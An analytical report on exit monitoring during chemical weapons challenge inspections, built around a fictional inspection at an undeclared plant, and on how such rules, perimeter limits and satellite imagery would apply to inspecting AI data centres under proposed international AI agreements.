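### Exercises since the treaty took effect

By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW representatives. According to Tucker, these trials were limited because their teams had only about ten people, while a major military or industrial site could require a much larger team. The Soviet team was twice as large as these ten-person teams but smaller than the team of 30 inspectors in the workshop's scenario.

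The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) mentions training exercises ranging from simple call-outs to "full-scale inspection trials". A full-scale trial may cover every stage of an inspection without using a full-sized team. The paper doesn't give team sizes for these exercises, but it lists the rapid deployment of large teams with heavy equipment among the problems the Secretariat was still working on.

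More recent training has also used small groups. The 13 inspectors who trained in Slovakia in 2025 could have staffed only two posts around the clock, with two people at each and one person left for everything else.

Few accounts describe inspectors checking vehicles. The Soviet team checked vehicles, and so did the inspectors at the commercial plant who had to choose among dozens of them at a shift change. Neither trial showed how a full-sized team would cover several gates for days.

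Language barriers can also weaken exit monitoring. In a mock challenge inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75% of what they heard. An inspector at a gate who can't read a cargo manifest depends on an interpreter, who may work for the inspected state.

### A fictional plant with four gates

To examine what the small trials had left out, participants in the 2002 workshop discussed each stage of a fictional case written by Thomas Cataldo of the US Department of Defense. In it, the United States suspects a state called Erehwon of making and storing chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared chemical and light-industry complex.

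The complex covers about 700 acres (2.8 square kilometres), close to the size of the Soviet depot. It has about 50 structures, three road gates and one rail gate. About 600 people work there. The evidence comes from infrared images of unusual activity at night, an intercepted call about a shortage of ingredients, and an American paediatrician who met one of the workers.

The OPCW decides to send 30 inspectors, but the airlines have only ten seats left on each flight. It therefore sends an advance team of four on Tuesday 2 July, with the other 26 following on three flights the next day. The main events are as follows, treating all the times in the scenario as local:

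| Time | Hours since Erehwon learned the location | Hours since the advance team landed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 4 a.m. | 0 | – | Director-General notifies Erehwon |
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | 13 | 0 | Advance team lands, 40 minutes late |
| Wednesday, 5 a.m. | 25 | 12 | Erehwon must have started self-monitoring |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | 29 | 16 | Erehwon proposes an alternative perimeter |
| Wednesday, 9 p.m. | 41 | 28 | Equipment check ends and the two sides agree on a perimeter |
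| Thursday, 2 a.m. | 46 | 33 | Inspectors reach the area |
| Sunday, 5 a.m. | 121 | 108 | Inspectors enter the site |
| Following Wednesday, 5 p.m. | 205 | 192 | Inspection ends |

Erehwon can comply with the rule on self-monitoring and still leave the exits unrecorded for 25 hours. Those hours include all of Tuesday's working day, which normally runs from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. in the production areas. A truck carrying evidence could leave among the ordinary deliveries. The site also has a waste-treatment plant that serves other factories and runs day and night, so a tanker of chemical waste would look normal at any hour.

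The inspectors reach the area 46 hours after the notification, partly because of Erehwon's decisions. Erehwon proposes an alternative perimeter that follows a railway, a highway and a river. This puts part of the perimeter band on public land, where inspectors should have fewer problems with private owners. By 10 a.m. on Wednesday, OPCW headquarters has told the advance team to accept the proposal if the line moves to the other bank of the river.

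Erehwon insisted that nobody leave until the other inspectors had landed and it had examined all the equipment. If it had agreed and let the advance team leave immediately, the team would have arrived at 3 p.m. after the five-hour drive, 11 hours earlier than it did. Erehwon didn't accept the change to the perimeter until 9 p.m., four hours after the treaty's limit for talks at the airport, but it still got the inspectors to the area within 36 hours.

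Erehwon then makes the inspectors wait the full 108 hours before letting them inside. When they enter on Sunday, they still have to watch the gates while they search the buildings. On Monday they learn that Erehwon has told all the workers to stay at home for the rest of the inspection, leaving only the manager. Officials present this as a favour, because the team can now seal every gate but one.

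The inspectors meet more resistance inside. On Tuesday, Erehwon lets them see only 5 of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random. If one of the 15 rooms contained evidence, they would have a one-in-three chance of picking it. The five rooms are empty, and Erehwon refuses to show the team what looks like a high-security area elsewhere in the building. Several workshop participants thought the inspectors should have been able to walk through the whole building before choosing the rooms.

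On Wednesday, Erehwon refuses to let the team sample what look like drums of chemical waste and offers effluent from the waste-treatment plant instead. The results show no sign of a chemical weapon. The inspectors leave with ambiguities unresolved, and Erehwon demands that the United States pay its expenses, its lost profits and damages for the bad publicity.

No suspicious vehicle appears at a gate in the story, so the case tests the logistics of exit monitoring but not how well it works against someone trying to get past the inspectors.

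### How many inspectors the gates need

The inspectors at the Chamberlain Facility keep two people at each of three posts: two road gates that need constant monitoring, and a highway bridge with a view of the fence along the river. They seal the other gates and open them only when necessary. The number of people needed to staff posts around the clock is

posts × people per post × (24 / length of a shift in hours).

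With eight-hour shifts, three posts of two people each take 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 inspectors. That leaves 12 of the 30 for all the other work. The number changes quickly with the number of posts:

| Posts, with two people at each | Inspectors needed | Left from a team of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 6 | 24 |
| One gate and the bridge | 12 | 18 |
| Two gates and the bridge, as in the scenario | 18 | 12 |
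| All four gates and the bridge | 30 | 0 |

Staffing every gate and the bridge would leave the team with nobody to inspect the buildings. A ten-person team, the usual size in the trials, would have four people left after staffing one post. A trial with so few people can show how to search a truck or fill in a log, but not how to watch several exits for a week.

The inspectors can spare 18 people fairly easily before they enter the site. In the scenario, they spend 75 hours outside the perimeter, where their only other fieldwork is sampling and checking the boundary. The shortage of inspectors begins on Sunday morning, when the 84-hour inspection starts.

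The workshop report divides each inspector's day into eight hours of active inspection, eight of reporting and support, and eight of rest. Each inspector therefore has 28 hours of active inspection in the 84-hour period. The 12 who are not at the gates have 336 hours between them, or just under seven per structure. If nobody had to watch the exits, 30 inspectors would have almost 17 hours per structure.

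Even these seven hours are an overestimate, because the 12 probably include the team leader, the deputy, the logistics officer and the paramedic. The workshop report also calls for two groups to interview staff, experts to audit documents and a scribe for each group that deals with the hosts. Someone also has to run the laboratory.

The workshop's general advice could require even more people. It suggests three or four groups of two or three inspectors each to watch the main gate, other important parts of the perimeter and key buildings the team plans to inspect later. Covering three shifts would take 18 to 36 people, and the upper figure is more than the whole team. Watching key buildings is still worthwhile because someone can move evidence between buildings without passing a gate, especially if the inspected state has enlarged the perimeter.

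Equipment could also run short. The scenario's list includes three hand-held radios, five pairs of binoculars and four cameras for 30 people. One radio at each of three posts would leave none for the command centre or the inspectors inside. In the Soviet trial, the depot lent a radio to each group and to the team leader. In a real inspection, a hostile host could listen in, so the workshop report advises teams without encrypted radios to agree on code words beforehand.

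The inspectors at the gates would mostly be specialists whose skills the team also needs elsewhere. The OPCW had 173 full-time inspectors in 2002: 69 chemical production technologists and industrial chemists, 50 munitions specialists, 25 production logisticians, 20 analytical chemists, and 9 paramedics and medical specialists. A team of 30 would have taken about 17% of them, and would take nearly a third of today's smaller inspectorate.

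### Seals, high posts and an advance team

Sealing gates reduces staffing needs the most, freeing six inspectors for each gate they would otherwise have to staff. A broken seal shows that someone opened the gate, but not what went through. If inspectors check a seal every four hours and find it broken, a truck that left through the gate may have had almost four hours to get away. Sealing therefore suits gates that the site rarely uses, and it works best when an inspector watches each time one is opened.

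Sending the workers home, as Erehwon does, makes the site easier to seal but harder to inspect. Once one gate is enough, the team can cut its three posts to two, at the gate and the bridge, which frees six people. There are also far fewer private cars, which inspectors have no right to search. But the inspectors lose almost everyone they could have interviewed, and they are delayed inside because nobody can find the keys to several buildings. A state might make this offer to be helpful or, if it is guilty, to keep its chemists from being questioned. Before agreeing, inspectors could ask for a few named employees to stay.

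A high post can replace several people along a fence, but few sites have a view as good as the one from the bridge at the Chamberlain Facility. If each post could see 1 kilometre of a boundary as long as the Soviet depot's, watching all of it would take seven posts and 42 inspectors, at two per post. In woodland, darkness or fog, each post would see less, so the team would need more people or would have to rely on patrols and agreed sensors.

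An advance team mainly saves time. If Erehwon had let the team leave at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, after the team handed over the requested perimeter, the inspectors could have been at the gates by 11 p.m., 19 hours after the notification instead of 46 and six hours before Erehwon had to start its own record. The team in the scenario has four people, one fewer than the five that the workshop report recommends for a site with four gates.

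However, these four people would have had to watch four gates for more than 20 hours until their colleagues arrived. The first ten colleagues were due to land at 2:35 p.m. on Wednesday, so even if they left the airport immediately, they could not have relieved the advance team until about 7:35 p.m. All the team's equipment was also on a later flight, so the advance team would have had little more than notebooks. A realistic plan would combine an advance team with the inspected state's own cameras and guards.

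The advance team is useful even if the inspected state keeps it at the airport, because the treaty's deadlines run from the moment the team lands. In the scenario, Erehwon's deadlines run from 5 p.m. on Tuesday, almost 26 hours before the last ten inspectors are due to land. If the OPCW had waited until all 30 inspectors could travel together, the deadlines would have been correspondingly later.

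The OPCW could also use inspection assistants, whom the convention allows for tasks such as security, administration and interpretation. It had none in 2002, and inspectors did much of this work as a secondary duty. An assistant who could read the local language would be well suited to logging vehicles and checking manifests, leaving the chemists free to inspect. The OPCW would need to plan ahead, because states must have the chance to approve assistants before they join a team.

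### Why the trials say little about evasion

A cooperative trial can show whether a procedure is practical. It can reveal that a team has too few radios, that a briefing is useless or that dozens of cars leave at once. The same problems should also arise in a hostile inspection, and they would probably be worse. The evidence that large sites need large teams is therefore fairly strong. The clearest example is fictional, but the team size needed depends mostly on the number of gates and the length of a shift.

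The trials provide much weaker evidence about how often inspectors would catch a violator. A trial at a site with nothing illegal can show whether inspectors make false accusations, but not whether they would miss a violation. The Soviet team's correct conclusion about the depot therefore doesn't show that it would have found chemical weapons if some had been there. Trials with advance notice, like the one at the depot, also don't test the hours after notification, when a guilty state would be most active.

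The workshop report describes the briefings in exercises at US military sites as among the worst, because the hosts tended to make them as uninformative as possible. Such briefings give inspectors good practice in dealing with secrecy. However, hosts who want to protect a radar can keep it covered until the inspectors leave, while hosts who want to get rid of nerve agent may have to send a truck through a gate.

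A more informative trial would give some of the site's staff a marked crate and a box of documents to smuggle out, and reward them for succeeding. The inspectors would know that someone might try, but not when or how. The staff should be free to use private cars and to start before the inspectors arrive, since a real violator could do both.

Measuring the detection rate with any precision would take many attempts. If inspectors stopped 10 of 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. A few attempts would still help to find exits and tricks that nobody had thought of.

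## What an AI inspection would need to keep from leaving

Negotiators wrote the chemical treaty's exit rules with drums, shells and tankers in mind. An AI data centre also holds some large items, such as racks of accelerators that need a truck to move. But much of what inspectors would look for is files, which staff can copy or delete without opening a gate. An AI agreement that copied the chemical rules would therefore control large hardware fairly well but would hardly control files.

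### What exists in late 2026

No agreement in force gives foreign or international inspectors short-notice access to an AI facility. The nearest thing is an arrangement that the United States and China announced in September 2026, which consists of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before a further round of talks in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary listed the talks' aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up incident alerts (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The list did not include inspections. President Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military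 SI*).

Governments have limited powers even over their own companies. No US federal law makes AI developers report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. A bill in Congress would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most advanced models for testing, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. An American agency testing American models would be very different from foreign inspectors monitoring a facility's exits.

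### A draft treaty with its own challenge inspections

The most detailed proposal comes from the campaign to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The book's companion website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which warns readers to treat many of its numbers only as guesses. The treaty would create its own inspection agency and Executive Council, and its *Article X* provides for AI challenge inspections.

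A revised version followed in November 2025, when Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they modelled the inspections on the chemical treaty. The differences are considerable:

| | Chemical treaty (binding) | Draft on the book's website | November 2025 version |
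|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to inspect | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it | A majority of the Council must approve | The Council must approve by consensus |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after inspectors land | 24 hours after the agency calls the inspection | 24 hours after the Council calls it |
| What officials may inspect at the exits | Vehicles, except private cars | People and all vehicles | People and all vehicles |
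| Who inspects at the exits | The inspection team | The agency or any member state | Any member state |
| Maximum number | None | 20 a year in each state | 20 a year in each state |

The most important change is that the Council would decide by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, and Article X doesn't exclude the inspected state from the decision, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that no AI agreement can work without those two countries. That may be true, but the right to request an inspection would then be useful mainly against countries without a veto.

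The 24-hour limit is much stricter than the chemical one. It starts when the agency or Council calls the inspection, so a team flying in from abroad could spend most of it travelling, and it is unclear who would be at the gates until the team arrived. Declared sites could manage because the draft's *Article VII* gives them continuous on-site verification, possibly with resident inspectors. An undeclared site would have no inspectors nearby unless a member state sent officials from its embassy.

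Article X also leaves out much of what Part X regulates. It does not set rules for drawing a boundary, require the inspected state to record exits, or ban deleting or transmitting files in the 24 hours before access.

### Verification hardware and automatic alarms

Other researchers would rely less on a state's accusation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special verification hardware inside data centres, plus a jointly verified data centre that could check confidential records without revealing them. Equipment already running before a dispute would then perform many of the tasks that the chemical treaty gives to a visiting team.

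Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the Uppsala researchers who studied inspections in earlier treaties, propose using on-site visits to back up a Global AI Monitoring Network. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with usage data that operators volunteered. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection. They want the trigger to be automatic because, they argue, states don't invoke challenge inspections against a violator with a great-power patron. The chemical treaty's challenge inspection procedure has never been used, which is consistent with that argument.

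An automatic trigger could also help with exits, because an alarm could immediately require the site to start recording them. But false alarms would lead to needless inspections. If the network watched 500 sites and each set off one false alarm every two years, there would be 250 needless inspections a year. A less sensitive trigger would miss more violations, and a state could still weaken the network by volunteering little data. The Uppsala researchers list calibrating the triggers as work still to do.

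### Objections to inspecting AI sites

Inspectors can count chips today but can't reliably establish what a dishonest operator computed on them. This is why experts can seem to disagree about whether such inspections are feasible now, though their judgements are compatible. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research holds that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates surprise inspections as deployable, though labour-intensive. But it reports that Brundage and colleagues consider the highest level of AI auditing "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level combines short-notice visits with destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring for active deception.

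A political objection is that states may take a long time to accept inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats data-centre inspections as a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. It suggests limiting inspectors to the largest clusters, and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with remote monitoring.

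Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make agreement harder. To check a training run, inspectors may ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. This information also reveals how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. The other side's domestic critics then use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis makes the problem worse, because a rival can extract more secrets from the same data.

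Daley's argument is strongest against inspections of what the chips compute. A log of trucks at a gate reveals much less, though over several months it could still show how quickly a site replaces its hardware. He also warns that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". This objection applies more to exit controls than to most measures, because they begin only after someone has become suspicious.

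Chemical inspections are also a poor guide to how AI inspectors would judge what they found. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same GPU cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, so finding one proves little. They expect inspection protocols to need continuous revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Recruiting inspectors would also be hard, since OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

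### Preserving evidence

An exit control at an AI site could have three aims: preserving evidence, stopping prohibited work from resuming elsewhere, and keeping the hardware count accurate. A measure that achieves one may not help with the others.

Suppose that an AI agreement limits the size of training runs and a developer has secretly exceeded the limit. The evidence would include the run's logs, the code, the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals so that training can restart after a fault. The developer can destroy all of this without removing anything from the site, so even perfect exit monitoring would not detect it. If the drives are encrypted, the developer only has to erase the keys, which takes seconds however much data the drives hold.

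Staff at a chemical plant can also destroy evidence on site, but they have to neutralise the chemical and clean the equipment, and breakdown products may remain. At an AI facility, erasing an encryption key may leave no recoverable data. Inspectors could still check electricity bills, look for backups at other sites and interview staff. This might show that a very large computation took place, but perhaps not what it produced.

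The protection therefore has to exist before the challenge. Daley's example agreement would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records. If they regularly sent copies or hashes to an outside body, that body could detect later deletions. A ban on deletion from the moment of notification would also help, but it would have to be narrow, perhaps covering only the logs and checkpoints of large runs, because a working data centre deletes temporary files all the time.

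Managed access gives the inspected state the right to log off its computers. That is reasonable at a pesticide plant, where the suspicion concerns a reactor. It would be harmful at an AI site because the computers themselves are under suspicion, so an AI agreement would need a different way to protect the secrets on them.

### Stopping the work from resuming elsewhere

Copying a file evades a different control. If an engineer sends the latest checkpoint to another site, the inspectors still find all the evidence and the right number of accelerators, but anyone with the checkpoint, the code, the data and enough accelerators can continue the run from that checkpoint.

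A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can transmit that in 80 seconds. A checkpoint for resuming training also holds working values that the training method needs, so it may be several times larger. A 6-terabyte checkpoint would take eight minutes to transmit. The developer may also already have a copy at a second site, from routine backups made long before anyone requested an inspection.

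Verification therefore requires finding accelerators elsewhere that could continue the work, as well as watching the exits. According to the notes on Article V at If Anyone Builds It, intelligence services can probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia accelerator that the draft uses as its unit), might be able to locate sites with 1,000, and would probably find it quite difficult to locate sites with fewer than 100.

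The draft would put every cluster of more than 16 H100s under monitoring and ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. By its estimate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. At the same rate, 1,000 would take about 12 days, and a site that size might escape detection. It would need even less time if it started from a copied checkpoint. MIRI also points out that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread their training over many small ones.

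Another approach would make the copy less useful at its destination. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed in October 2026 that for about ten years chip makers produce only "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones. Two of them explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A copied checkpoint would then be of little use to someone with only the new chips. However, chips that people already own could still train models, and a finished model would not need more training.

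### Keeping the hardware count true

The chemical exit rules are most useful for counting hardware, because accelerators can't be copied. If a truck took away 72 accelerators, inspectors with a baseline inventory could find that 72 were missing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose jointly monitored portals through which all chips would enter and leave. They consider this feasible in less than two years and expect data centres' existing fences and cameras to be sufficient. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding tamper-evident cameras and checking during construction that a building has no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters.

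An undeclared site may have no baseline count of its hardware, so inspectors watching the exits could see that hardware left but not what fraction of the total it was. The count also depends on deliveries, which the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts from inspection. A site could bring in broken servers and send out the same number of working ones, and inspectors would not detect the swap unless they tested or identified the hardware.

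The three aims can also conflict. If the draft's agency couldn't verify how a site was using its chips, Article VII would require the operator to power them off. This would stop prohibited work, but it would also erase the accelerators' working memory, so inspectors might want a copy of the running job first. Disconnecting the site's external fibre would stop further copying, but it would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the violation.

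### From a rack to a beam of light

The table lists what could leave a data centre, from heaviest to lightest. The masses are approximate, and the removal times are rough estimates for a prepared crew, not test results.

| Item | Mass or size | Time to remove | Would the chemical exit rules catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | About 1.4 tonnes for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, with 72 accelerators | Several hours, including power, cooling and network connections | Yes: inspectors may log the truck and search it under managed access |
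| Server | 130 to 140 kg for Nvidia's DGX H100 or B200, with eight accelerators each | 30 to 60 minutes, with a lift | Yes in a company van, no in an employee's own pickup |
| Single accelerator | About 1.2 kg and 27 cm long for an H100 on a plug-in card | 10 to 20 minutes | Only in a company vehicle |
| Solid-state drive | 10 × 7 × 1.5 cm and under 200 g; the largest hold more than 100 terabytes | Under a minute | Only in a company vehicle |
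| Memory card | 15 × 11 × 1 mm and under 1 g; holds up to 2 terabytes | Seconds to pocket, but hours to fill | In practice no, because people are exempt |
| Data over fibre | No mass | 80 seconds per terabyte at 100 gigabits a second | No, because no vehicle leaves |

The rules work best for heavy items, but the heaviest items are not always the most important. A technician could carry out one of the largest drives in a jacket, and that drive could hold 100 copies of the 1-terabyte model. The draft treaty would let officials inspect people at the exits, but a fingernail-sized memory card would still be hard to find.

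Weight is more helpful for the hardware count. Sixteen H100 cards, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, weigh about 19 kilograms and fit in the boot of a private car, so they could leave in one trip without a search. Removing 10,000 cards this way would take 625 trips, which inspectors could log and film. A thousand H100s in their servers weigh about 16 tonnes and could fit on one large lorry, which inspectors would have the right to search.

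Stolen hardware also needs a suitable site. A GB200 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so it is of little use in an ordinary warehouse. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes AI facilities as difficult to relocate because they need industrial-scale power and dedicated cooling and rely on a few grid and fibre connections. Someone planning to continue the work elsewhere would probably prefer to move the files and use accelerators already installed at the other site.

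### The perimeter rules on a shared campus

An example shows what would happen if an AI agreement adopted Part X's boundary rules unchanged. Suppose that a fenced campus measures 800 by 600 metres and has two gates:

- Hall A, 200 by 100 metres, has two tenants: the AI developer under suspicion and a bank.
- Hall B, 150 metres away, houses a cloud company and a government agency.
- The cooling plant, 50 by 100 metres, stands 15 metres from the end of Hall A, and pipes connect the two.
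- The electricity company's substation is 60 metres deep and has its own fence, which begins 30 metres outside the campus fence.
- Fibre enters from two directions. The nearest manholes are 20 metres outside the campus fence on one side and 120 metres outside it on the other.

The requesting state wants to inspect only the developer. It can't draw a line between the developer and the bank, because the perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building. The bank is therefore inside the perimeter, and only managed access protects its servers. The requesting state can't easily leave out the cooling plant either. A line 10 metres from Hall A would pass 5 metres from the plant and cross the pipes, which arguably count as a structure. A requested perimeter around both buildings encloses about 3.4 hectares.

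The inspected state could propose a line 10 metres outside the campus fence. This would enclose about 51 hectares, 15 times as much. It would fail the area test and probably the distance test, but it would follow an existing security barrier and could become final by default.

The larger boundary has advantages for counting hardware, because all the campus's trucks have to use the two gates and 12 inspectors could staff both around the clock in pairs. But it would let the developer wheel servers from Hall A to Hall B without passing an inspector. The smaller boundary would put inspectors between the halls, but it is unclear whether a trolley counts as a vehicle and whether the technician pushing it is exempt from inspection. Neither boundary would stop the developer from renting accelerators from the cloud company next door and sending its files there over the campus network.

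With the larger boundary, the substation falls partly within the 50-metre band. Inspectors may stand next to it, but they need the inspected state's agreement to enter any structure there. They can't point a thermal camera at the transformers from the campus side, because the rules forbid facing it outward, or from the far side, because that is beyond the band. The requesting state could instead draw the boundary around the substation, 10 metres outside its fence, but then inspectors might not reach the electricity meters until they were let into the site. Inspectors also have a right to sample the cooling plant's waste water, but it contains no trace of what the accelerators computed.

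The rules are least suited to the fibre cables. Part X defines exits by the vehicles that use them, so a cable is not an exit and nobody has to record what passes through it. The nearer manhole is inside the band, but inspectors would need the inspected state's agreement to open it and attach a network tap. The other manhole is out of the inspectors' reach, and a tap on one route would miss anything the developer sent by the other. An AI agreement could instead count every external cable as an exit and give inspectors access to the first point where they could measure its traffic, however far that was from the fence. This should be practical if the campus has only a few cables.

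Sharing a site makes each of these measures harder to justify. The bank and the government agency may use the same fibre as the developer, so disconnecting it would hamper their normal operation. The agency has good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from its racks, and the developer could exploit this by putting machines in the agency's or the bank's locked area. The draft treaty's Article V asks states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, although If Anyone Builds It accepts that separating them may be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

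A cheaper remedy would be for operators to file a plan of each campus in advance, showing the tenant of every rack and the owner and route of every cable. There is a precedent in the OPCW, which keeps the boundaries of declared chemical facilities on file. An undeclared AI site would have no such plan, so inspectors would have to find its cables themselves.

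## Overhead imagery and remote sensing of the site

For up to 48 hours before the inspectors reach the gates, overhead imagery may be the only outside view of the site. Satellites can photograph it without anyone's consent, but they pass at intervals, clouds and darkness block the view on many passes, and a picture of a truck rarely shows its load. At an AI data centre, satellite images can help estimate the site's size, but they would probably not show that someone had removed a tenth of its hardware.

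### Aircraft need permission

The inspected state "may" provide aerial access to the site at the inspection team's request, under paragraph 40 of Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The state can refuse without giving a reason. The paragraph does not specify who would supply the aircraft, how low it could fly or which cameras it could carry.

This is little help in the hours before arrival, because the team has to make the request and normally first meets its hosts at the airport. A helpful state could then fly the inspectors over the site on the way there, so they could see all the gates before they arrived. Flying a drone over the perimeter band would probably also need the state's agreement, since Part X doesn't list flying among the activities inspectors may carry out there by right.

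### How satellite pictures could reach the inspectors

Arms-control specialists call satellites and similar tools "national technical means" because a state can use them to check on another state without the other's approval. The IAEA routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan its inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

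Part X doesn't mention satellites, but satellite images could still reach a challenge inspection team. The requesting state could include them in its request, as part of the information behind its concern. The team bases its inspection plan on the information "available and appropriate to it", which could include images. The requesting state's observer could also hear from their embassy that trucks had gathered at one gate and recommend that the inspectors look there. Nothing in Part X stops the OPCW from buying commercial images itself.

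Governments have a good reason to hold back their best images. The Director-General must send the inspection request to the inspected state, which would therefore receive any image enclosed with it. A sharp image reveals how much detail the satellite can capture, and the shadows in it show roughly when the satellite passed overhead. In August 2019, President Trump tweeted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad, and amateur satellite watchers soon worked out which American spy satellite had taken it.

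A government could describe an image and keep the image itself secret, but then the inspectors would have to trust the accuser. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this problem among the drawbacks of national intelligence, which outsiders find hard to verify. Commercial images avoid much of the problem because the inspected state and the Executive Council can buy the same ones.

However, a government can restrict commercial images too. During the war with Iran in 2026, the American company Planet Labs delayed new pictures of the Gulf region by four days, then extended the delay to fourteen days and widened it to all of Iran, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In April it began withholding them indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so. Even the original four-day delay would outlast the 48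 hours before inspectors reach the gates, and a fourteen-day delay would outlast the whole challenge inspection.

### Optical, radar and thermal sensors

Commercial satellites carry three kinds of sensor that could be useful here. The figures in the table are approximate, and the revisit times are for favourable conditions.

| Sensor | Smallest detail | How often it can look | At night? | Through cloud? |
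|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, high resolution | 30 cm | Several times a day, with a large fleet | No | No |
| Optical, daily survey | 3 m | Once a day | No | No |
| Radar, high resolution | 25 cm | Several times a day, with a large fleet | Yes | Yes |
| Thermal, Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | Every eight days, with both satellites | Yes | No |

Optical images are the easiest to interpret. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a truck 2.5 metres wide is about eight pixels across, which is enough to tell a dump truck from a flatbed. A standard 200-litre drum is only two pixels across. At 3 metres per pixel, the truck is less than one pixel wide and appears as a short smudge.

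Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work in the dark and through cloud. Metal vehicles show up brightly, but their type is harder to identify, and the microwaves don't penetrate a steel trailer. Radar can also help monitor exits, because a computer can compare two images taken from the same position and pick out ground disturbed in between, including tyre tracks on dirt or gravel. The tracks can reveal that a vehicle passed hours earlier, but this doesn't work on asphalt, and rain or wind can spoil the comparison.

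Thermal sensors measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Each Landsat thermal pixel covers a hectare, so the satellites can detect a warm industrial site but not a truck. Sharper instruments exist. HotSat-1, built for the British company SatVu, had a resolution of about 3.5 metres, but it failed in December 2023, six months after launch.

### Catching a truck at the loading dock

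If loading a truck takes two hours and a satellite passes every six, the chance of a pass during loading that starts at a random time is 2 / 6, or one in three. More generally, if loading takes *L* hours and passes are *T* hours apart, the chance is *L* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1.

That assumes every image is usable. If the satellite is optical, half its passes are at night and clouds spoil half of the rest, so only one image in four is usable and the chance of photographing the truck falls to one in twelve.

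A guilty state would also time its loading to avoid the satellites. Amateurs publish the orbits of many satellites, and operators publish others, so the state can work out when the next pass is due. With six hours between passes, it could load two trucks in every gap and clear the yard before the next pass. In 48 hours it could send out 16 loads without any of them appearing in an image. Enough satellites to provide a usable image every two hours would catch any two-hour loading done outdoors, but the state could still load trucks inside a building.

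Counting the loads is harder than detecting that loading took place. If the site loads one truck after another all day, four images taken six hours apart will each show a truck at the dock. If the trucks look alike, those images could mean twelve departures or one truck that stayed parked all day.

The images are most useful when compared with the inspected state's record of vehicle exits. Suppose an image at 2 p.m. shows a tanker in the yard, an image at 8 p.m. shows the yard empty, and the gate log has no departures in between. The tanker may have moved into a shed, but the inspectors now know to ask where it went and to check the shed.

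An AI agreement could make overhead images more useful by limiting concealment. Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing from the START nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. A similar rule for data centres could, for example, forbid new canopies over loading docks.

### Sixteen trucks at Fordow

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain. American bombers struck it on the night of 21–22 June 2025, and the satellite company Maxar then released images taken on 19 and 20 June. On 19 June, 16 cargo trucks stood along the road to the tunnel entrance. By the next day, most had moved about a kilometre along the road, other trucks and several bulldozers had appeared near the entrance, and one truck stood beside it.

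Reports differed on what the trucks in the images were doing. Solomon (2025), in *Did Iran Just Sneak Out Critical Nuclear Material from Fordow?*, reported that the trucks had moved unidentified equipment to another location. TWZ's *Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* (2025) concluded that Iran was filling the tunnels with earth, probably to keep out a ground raid.

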